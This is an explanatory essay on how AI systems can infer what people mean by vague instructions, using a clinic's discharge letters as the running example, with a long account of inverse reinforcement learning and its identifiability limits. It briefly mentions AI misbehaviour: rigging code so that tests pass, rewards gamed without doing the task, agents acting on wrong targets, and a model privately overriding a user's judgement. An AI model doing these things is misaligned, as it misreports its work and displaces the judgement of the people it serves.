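# Inferring what people mean by vague instructions, and how much inverse reinforcement learning should weigh

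## What must a helper work out when an instruction is vague?

People often give AI systems a task without saying exactly what they want. They may be in a hurry or lack the technical words, and often they have not decided. The system then has to infer the goal from other evidence. It can read about how experts do such work, survey the people the work affects, ask the person who gave the instruction, or watch what people do. Researchers have built the most formal theory around watching, in a field called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is an open question how much a system should rely on IRL compared with the other three methods.

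A *vague task* is one whose instruction could be satisfied by several materially different results. Suppose a clinic manager tells an AI assistant to "make our discharge letters better". A clinic writes a discharge letter when it has finished treating a patient, and sends one copy to the patient and another to the family doctor. Better could mean shorter, because nobody reads past the first page. It could also mean plainer, so that patients understand which medicines to take, or fuller, so that the family doctor can take over without having to phone. These aims conflict, since a fuller letter is longer, and the abbreviations that save a doctor time make the letter harder for a patient to understand. An assistant that picks one reading may therefore do the wrong job, even if it carries out that reading flawlessly.

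### What the instruction leaves open

Besides the result she wants, the manager has standards that she would never think to mention, such as keeping the letters medically accurate and in the same file format. The assistant must also work out which means are acceptable. It could improve the letters by rewriting a template, or it could open the records system and alter four hundred letters already on file. She did not forbid the second, but she would be appalled by it. Finally, the instruction leaves open whose wishes count. The manager gives the order, but clinicians sign the letters, and patients and family doctors have to use them. If patients want plain words and doctors want detail, the assistant cannot tell from her instruction which to favor.

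Unstated limits on how a task may be done already cause trouble for software agents that run live computer systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used set-ups of the agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks drawn from real incidents. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the intent, how precisely it named the target and how far a mistake could spread, while keeping the safe action the same. Unclear targets were the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, and signs that a mistake would spread widely had only a weak effect. An assistant with that habit would be only slightly more careful with a change that affected every patient's file.

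Vagueness differs from missing information and from ambiguity. If the manager asks the assistant to post a letter to a patient's doctor but leaves out the address, information is missing, and the one right answer is probably in the patient's record. If she writes "tidy up the notes on discharge", the instruction is ambiguous because "discharge" could mean patients going home or fluid from a wound. She had one meaning in mind, and the assistant can find it from the surrounding text or by asking a single question. With a vague word like "better", she may not have settled on a meaning. She may never have considered whether clearer explanations are worth an extra half page, and asking her may lead her to form a view on the spot.

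Researchers who study language models mostly call the general problem underspecification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard it as a common feature of human language. Better-written instructions will therefore reduce it but not remove it.

### How models fill the gaps

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated ten of the twenty, and the team checked whether the outputs also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. On average, though, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%, and in the worst case by 93.1%.

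Models guessed 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in some cases, such as a weather warning in travel advice. Yang and colleagues think that developers train common format habits into their models, whereas corner cases are hard to predict. Discharge letters have many corner cases, such as patients who take a blood thinner or live alone. On this evidence, an assistant would probably write a tidy letter but might well leave out a sentence that only one patient in fifty needs.

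A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so when its version changes. When Yang and colleagues moved a prompt from one version of a model to the next, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because performance could drop by 19% as more requirements were added to the prompt. The models in these tests (GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3) are old, and the stronger ones guessed more of the unstated requirements, so current models would probably score higher.

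Newer agents still receive vague instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Three junior researchers used one such agent for two weeks, and the team collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final wording included information missing from the first. Among the 176, 45% had first lacked a boundary such as a time period or a population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer.

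The team then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks, gave both versions to three agents, and had another model grade each answer against the full question. Answers to the trimmed questions covered less of what the full question asked for. Removing a boundary or a technical term reduced coverage the most. Removing a stated preference reduced it less, often by too little to be statistically significant, but few of the benchmark questions contained preferences. One benchmark yielded 27 questions with a preference removed, against 274 with a boundary removed, and a real effect is easy to miss in a sample that small. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking them would do little to reveal that a report had answered a different question.

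The agents most often gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking the user. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those from agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. The agents' searches also changed, with fewer words coming from the user's question and more that had not appeared in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found so far. This suggests that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training.

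A model has no fixed score for coping with vague instructions, because its success also depends on its harness, the software that assembles its context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of model and harness on 48 agent tasks with different pieces of information missing. The same change of harness can raise one model's success and lower another's.

### What developers tell their models to do

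*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to find the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content.

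Claude should look beyond the immediate request for the person's final goals and "background desiderata", the standards a person might not mention even when explaining the goal. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though not necessarily fix them. One background desideratum here is that the program stay in the same coding language. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions and pay attention to their wellbeing. If a programmer asks Claude to edit code so that the tests pass and Claude can't find a proper solution, it should say so rather than rig the code to pass.

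Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals, on whose behalf the model acts, from other people whose interests deserve weight. The clinic manager is a principal and the patients are not, but their interests still matter, so Claude could not count a letter that confuses them as a success simply because the manager liked it. Under the guidance, Claude should also not make too many assumptions of its own about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the guidance also lists needless questions during simple tasks as a fault, and Claude has to judge for itself which questions are needless.

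OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't say what to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage, which describes two ways to go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and give the user a chance to reflect, without treating its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

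When a request is ambiguous, according to Mowshowitz, the model should cover every reading if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative, depending on the case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's picture of what people want. As for whose wishes count, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Users can now override the model's duty to control and communicate side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets that change, and also complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

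The discharge letters are a fair test of that complaint. Neither company's guidance settles whether the assistant should send three drafts, ask one question or go ahead with a confident rewrite. Both companies also present their guidance as an aim. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it.

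### Weighing the evidence about a goal

To find the most plausible reading of a request, a system has to weigh evidence, and a few terms make it possible to describe how. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number saying how good it is. One reward function for discharge letters would give higher numbers to letters with fewer words. Another would count how many patients can correctly repeat their instructions, and a third how many of the items a family doctor needs are there. The manager most likely wants some mixture:

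R(letter) = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × completeness

Her instruction doesn't specify the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, so much of the vagueness is about how to trade one quality off against another, such as how many extra lines a clearer explanation is worth.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. The assistant's policy might be to explain any new medicine in the first paragraph, and to send a single copy if the patient has no family doctor. A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing all or part of the task, such as a letter before and after the manager edits it.

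Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs about a goal as evidence comes in. The assistant starts with a *prior*, its probability for each candidate goal before it sees the evidence. It also needs a *likelihood* for each goal: the probability of this evidence if that goal were the true one. It multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products over all the goals, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the *posterior*:

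P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

Suppose the assistant watches the manager edit one letter. She first adds a sentence on why the clinic stopped a medicine, then deletes a table of laboratory values. The following calculation uses invented numbers.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the added sentence | Posterior | Likelihood of the deleted table | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
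| Shorter | 40% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Plainer for patients | 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Fuller for family doctors | 20% | 50% | 50% | 4% | 10% |

After the first edit, the products are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to 0.20, so the probability of "fuller" rises from 20% to 50%. That posterior becomes the prior for the second edit, which lowers the probability of "fuller" to 10%, because a manager who wanted fuller letters would hardly ever cut laboratory values.

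The conclusion depends mostly on the likelihoods, which are assumptions about the manager. If the clinic's software had forced her to fit the letter on one page, she might have cut the table whatever her goal was. All three likelihoods would then be about equal, and the assistant would learn almost nothing from the deletion. The conclusion also depends on which goals the assistant considers. If her real worry is complaints from patients' lawyers and the assistant has given that goal a probability of zero, no number of edits will raise it. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested behaved rather as if they were answering from the prior and never looking for evidence.

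For the discharge letters, the assistant can learn what any competent letter contains from published guidance and good examples, which helps with the unstated standards and gives it a sensible prior. A survey would reach the patients and family doctors, who take no part in the conversation. The manager can answer questions, including about limits on means, which a finished letter would not show. The assistant can also observe her edits, the letters that senior staff write, and the phone calls that family doctors make when something is missing. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this last kind of evidence, inferring a reward function from behaviour, given a model of how the person turns goals into actions.

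## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning refers to both the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour and the methods that address it, as Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. The two fields started separately and arrived at similar mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

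### The task with its reward missing

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual formal description of a task that takes several steps. It has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function R here depends only on the state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

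The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect from a starting state s₀:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen along the way. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Reinforcement learning approximates an optimal policy by trial and error, but somebody has to supply the reward. This is easy for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is unclear what the reward should be for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work.

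IRL takes the states, actions and transition probabilities as given and treats the reward as unknown. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment.

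For the discharge letters, a state could be the current draft and the patient's details, and an action could be a single edit by a clinician. The assistant would also need to know what the clinician knew. If she had just read that the patient is a retired nurse, leaving an abbreviation in the letter would reveal little about how much she values plain words.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

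The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. Write a₁ for whatever action the expert takes in each state. Then for every alternative action a, the reward has to satisfy this condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out:

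(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is now a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a₁ and P_a are tables of the transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of every state if the expert carries on as observed. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative would lead. The condition holds when the alternative never leads, on average, to more valuable states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition in a few lines. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the expert does there, so only the value of the next state can make one action better than another.

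Suppose that a clinic's letter template is either technical or plain. Each month a clinician can leave it alone or rewrite it in the other style. She always rewrites a technical template and always leaves a plain one. If a month with each template brings rewards r_tech and r_plain, the plain state is worth r_plain/(1 − γ) and the technical state is worth r_tech + γr_plain/(1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other reduces the whole condition to

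r_plain − r_tech ≥ 0

Her behaviour shows that she likes the plain template at least as much as the technical one. Rewards of 1 for the plain template and 0 for the technical one fit this behaviour, as do 5 and −100. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every policy is optimal when nothing brings any reward. For the same reason, the all-zero reward fits every person's behaviour on every task.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The first is for rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best one by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the reward. The second is for rewards that are small and nonzero in only a few states. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find the answer efficiently. With a cap of 1 and only a weak preference for small rewards, the method would return 1 for the plain template and −1 for the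 technical one. The clinician's choices determine which template gets the higher number, but how much higher depends on the cap.

This example also assumes that the assistant knows what she would do in every state. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for that case. They gave a third for the more realistic case in which the assistant has only a limited set of recorded trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a person went through.

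### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to match the expert's performance, whether or not they found the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, numbers that each measure one aspect of a state. The clinic manager probably wants a mixture of brevity, clarity and completeness, which has this form. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in.

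Add up each feature over time, with the usual discounting, and average over what might happen. This gives a list of totals μ(π) for each policy π, and the value of the policy is simply the weights times the totals:

V(π) = w · μ(π)

If a learner's totals match the expert's, the two policies have the same value under any weights, so the learner doesn't need to identify the right ones.

The algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps, including each new policy in the comparison, until no weights give the expert a margin above a chosen tolerance ε. A designer can then test the policies and pick one, or the system can choose one of several at random at the start of each run.

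Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features k and not on the number of states. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations in the worst case. Their driving experiment needed far fewer. The simulated car went faster than all the others on the highway, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to drive in a visibly similar way each time. IRL can infer a goal whether or not it is a good one. The algorithm's weight on colliding was −0.077 for a "nice" driver who avoided collisions and +0.234 for a "nasty" one who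 hit as many cars as possible.

If the features leave out something the expert cares about, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest part of the reward that they miss. A system can also match the expert's totals while behaving differently. If a clinician's letters average one page, for example, the method would not rule out a system that matched that average by sending half its patients two lines and the other half two pages.

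### Allowing for imperfect choices

Real people are not perfectly consistent, and a single careless edit can contradict every reward function that would explain the others. Most later methods therefore use a *noisily rational model*, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β she almost always takes the best option.

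Suppose a clinician repeatedly chooses between two letters that are equally good except that one is plainer, and she picks the plainer one 8 times in 10. Let w be the extra reward for plainness. The model gives

P(plainer) = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + 1) = 0.8

so exp(βw) = 4, and βw = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Her choices fix only this product. She might care moderately about plainness and choose fairly carefully (w = 1.39, β = 1), or care a great deal and choose carelessly (w = 13.9, β = 0.1). No number of further choices between such pairs would separate the two. If the assistant has seen only ten choices, even the product is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for her underlying rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which puts βw anywhere between −0.2 and 3.7.

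The ratio between two weights is easier to learn. Suppose that when two letters differ only by half a page in length, she picks the shorter one 6 times in 10. Then β times the weight on half a page is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If she is equally careful in both kinds of choice, β cancels out, and plainness matters to her about 3.4 times as much as saving half a page. The assistant can then predict that she will choose a plainer letter over one that is half a page shorter about 73% of the time, even if it has never seen her make that choice.

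Economists use the same formula but usually explain the randomness differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the person may be choosing perfectly based on things the observer can't see. The clinician may have picked the less plain letter twice because she slipped, or because those two patients were nurses. The percentages are the same either way, but the assistant should correct only a slip.

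### Whole routes instead of single choices

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to long sequences of actions, which they called paths. Like Abbeel and Ng, they required the model's feature totals to match the observed ones. Among all the probability distributions over paths that do this, they took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. It expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. For tasks where actions have certain results, the outcome is

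P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f is the list of the path's feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since θ · f is the path's reward, the probability is proportional to exp(reward). Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. There is no separate β because the weights already include it. This also rules out the mixture of two-line and two-page letters, which would give one-page letters no chance at all.

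To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the observed paths. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, turns out to be very simple:

gradient = observed features − expected features

Suppose drivers make three left turns per trip on average and the current weights predict five. The difference is −2, so the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns, recalculates the prediction and repeats until the predicted average matches the actual one. When each action always has the same result, the search can't get stuck on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

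Ziebart and colleagues applied the formula to whole paths because applying it at each junction can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. A junction-by-junction model gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each, while the path model gives all three the same probability, one third.

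They tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recording their positions over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They treated each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments as a state and used 22 features to describe the type of road, speed, lanes and turns. After discarding poor recordings, they learned from a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

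| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction model (best version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning any reward at all. The maximum entropy model matched about one percentage point more of the distance than its best rival, and nearly half of the trips still differed noticeably from the predicted route. This was the largest IRL problem that Ziebart and colleagues knew of at the time. Google Maps has since used IRL on 110 million trips, with a model of 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that it improved route quality by 16–24%.

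### A probability for every reward

The methods so far each return one set of weights or a policy. Ramachandran and Amir instead kept a probability for every reward function, using Bayes' rule. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise reward, isn't experimenting, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. For a series of observed states and actions,

P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(β × sum of Q*(s, a, R)) × P(R)

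Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R were the true reward. β is the parameter that Ramachandran and Amir called α. The prior, P(R), can include knowledge from outside the demonstrations. If most states probably don't matter, the prior can favour rewards near zero. If the task is to reach a goal, the prior can favour low rewards in most states and high ones in a few.

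This approach also shows that Ng and Russell's preferences, which looked like technical conveniences, were in effect beliefs about people. When the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, their algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours small rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that must settle on one policy does best, on average, by optimising the mean of the rewards it considers possible. After watching the manager edit one letter, the assistant gave a 30% probability to "shorter", 60% to "plainer" and 10% to "fuller". If all three rewards use comparable scales, it should write the letter that maximises 0.3 × brevity + 0.6 × clarity + 0.1 × completeness. Optimising only for "plainer", the most likely goal, would do worse on average. The proof doesn't cover the option of asking her what she wants.

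In tests on randomly generated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and it produced better policies. The demonstrations came from programs with known flaws, which are easier to list than people's flaws. One program had stopped learning slightly too early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

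The main practical obstacle is computation. To score a candidate reward, the system has to work out how a person with that reward would act, which means solving the MDP again. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this work by moving through the possible rewards in small steps and reusing the previous solution. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Researchers now mostly approximate state values with neural networks, since no table could hold every possible draft of a letter.

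### Copying the actions instead

Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrated actions without inferring the goal behind them. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns from recorded examples to predict which action the expert took in each situation. This method doesn't have to assume the expert chose well.

Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) give different results when the situation changes. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL looks for the features of the driver's trips that explain the turn. If roadworks close the road on the right, the copied turn is useless, but a system that has learned how drivers weigh time against distance can still compare the detours.

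Economists value their models for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and that rate has varied little, so past data can't show directly how buyers would respond to a much lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

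Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with copying the expert on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which held rewards. One copying program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else. IRL came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations, because it had to learn only a handful of weights and could use them to choose actions in squares the expert had never visited. The test favoured IRL because the program was given a model of how actions moved it around the grid, and the true reward was a weighted sum of the features it had.

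An inferred goal transfers to new cases only if it is the right one. Suppose the clinic replaces its letters with phone messages. A system that copied the clinicians may have learned to put the medicine table on page two, which doesn't apply to a phone message. A system that learned how they trade clarity against length can still rank the messages. But if the clinicians kept letters short only to save paper, the system would keep making messages short for no reason, and the past letters might not reveal the mistake. If the new cases closely resemble the old ones and there are plenty of examples, copying may do just as well and requires fewer assumptions.

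### Writing the inferred reward as code

Modern IRL methods usually store the reward in a neural network, which people can't easily read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program.

GRACE begins with recordings of an expert doing the task and, as negative examples, recordings of a program acting at random. A language model examines some of them and writes several candidate reward functions as code. An evolutionary search then improves the candidates, scoring each one higher when it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to states from the negative examples. The language model receives a promising candidate's code and states it scored badly, and rewrites the code. The best versions go on to the next round, for up to 100 rounds. If necessary, the system also trains an agent on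 the best reward function so far and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes ways of earning the reward without doing the task.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on simple errands in the BabyAI grid world, on simulated walking bodies in the MuJoCo physics program, and on an Android phone's clock app. They gave the language model no description of these environments, but in tasks with varying goals the reward program could read the user's instruction. In BabyAI, eight expert recordings per task were enough to produce rewards that ranked every expert state above every negative one, including in recordings held back for testing.

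The team then trained new agents on the inferred rewards. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others with GAIL, an established method in which a neural network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The table gives the success rates for some of the BabyAI tasks.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 recordings | GRACE, 8 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
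| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open a door identified by its location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-task training | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE sometimes beat the true reward because the true reward was given only for complete success, while the generated code could also reward getting closer. Sapora and colleagues conclude that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the baselines, but their results include exceptions. GRACE did much worse than the true reward on the matching door. On the MuJoCo humanoid, it scored 5,809 with one language model and 5,921 with another, against 6,521 for GAIL with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's body. Those models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B,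 are now old, and current ones might do better.

A person can find assumptions in readable code that would be hidden in a neural network. The program for setting a phone timer gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 once the digits match the request. It counts the job as done even if the timer isn't running. That may suit a benchmark task about entering a time, but not a user who needs the timer to run. If the instruction contains a bare number, the program treats it as minutes, and if it contains no number, the program defaults to one minute. The demonstrations were of people setting timers successfully, so they are very unlikely to have shown what to do when the user gives no time.

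Reading the comments isn't enough, however. In the reward for a one-legged hopping robot, a comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of a measurement, but the line subtracts reward when the value is negative. Together, that line and the next ones penalise any departure from zero.

The code can also leave out part of the goal. In a task that required opening two doors in a set order, GRACE often produced a reward that didn't depend on the order. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example, such as a recording of the doors opened in the wrong order, would easily fix such errors, but someone would first have to notice that the order mattered.

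## What can behaviour not show about what people want?

One more recording can correct a reward function that ignores the order of two doors, but some errors would survive any number of recordings. Several reward functions may predict exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of it will single one out. This is a failure of *identifiability*. The system's model of how the person turns goals into actions may also be wrong. This is *misspecification*, and more data may only make the system more confident in a wrong answer. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate either problem, except possibly in very narrow domains.

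How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. A system that only has to imitate clinicians can use a reward that differs from theirs, as long as it leads to similar letters, but one meant to serve their aims, or to write better letters than they do, needs their actual reward.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked what would remain uncertain if a system had unlimited data and a correct model of the person (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). They described this uncertainty as a set of changes to the reward function that would leave the data the same. The reward they considered can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

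One such change is *potential shaping*. Give every state a number Φ(s), and define a new reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a letter goes from draft to checked to sent, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 10 for a checked letter and 0 otherwise. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for checking the letter. It subtracts 10 from the reward for sending it, but one step later, so the loss is discounted to 9 and the two changes cancel. If the clinician checks the letter but never sends it, she loses 1 at every later step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. Her total reward is the same as without shaping whatever she does, so an observer can't tell whether she values having a checked letter on her desk or only cares about sending it. This ambiguity is harmless because potential shaping leaves the same policies optimal in every environment.

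Other changes to a reward are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose half of all patients read a posted letter, whatever the clinician writes in it. A reward of 10 for a read letter and 0 for an unread one averages 5 per letter, and so does a reward of 0 for a read letter and 10 for an unread one. The clinician's decisions about posting letters therefore fit both. If the clinic switches to phone messages that 90% of patients read, the first reward averages 9 per message and the second averages 1. An assistant that had learned the second would advise against the switch. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same.

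Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer who knows only which actions are best can rule out far fewer reward functions, because any that makes those actions best will fit. That is why rewards of 1 and 0 explained the clinician's choice of template as well as 5 and −100 did. An assistant can ignore the difference if it only has to pick a template. But to decide whether the plain template is worth an extra £2,000 a year, it needs to know how much better the clinician thinks the plain one is, and it can't infer that from her choices because she always picks the plain one.

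### When the person's reasoning is also unknown

So far the observer has known how the person chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs that produce it:

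p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some such pair. To see this, choose any reward you like and combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all. If a clinician always leaves the laboratory table out of her letters, all of these readings predict her actions perfectly:

| Reading | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
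| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

On the anti-rational reading, she wants the table in every letter and fails every time. Watching her in more clinics wouldn't help, because each reading can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Acting cautiously would not protect a system that accepted this uncertainty either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result that, for any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

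When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three readings in the table add only a line or two of code to π, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

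Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. If we negate the reward in the true pair of planner and reward, and change the planner to reverse the sign before planning, the two changes cancel. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language that gives the true pair a very short name, but they would need to know the true pair first.

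Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the readings in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this effect and an explanation of why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Critics could dispute this argument, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it.

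The solution is to add what Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. These beliefs can't come from observation alone. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational reading.

### A complete table of behaviour

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Christiano called the problem "easy" because it removes all the usual obstacles, such as limited data, but he still considered it wide open.

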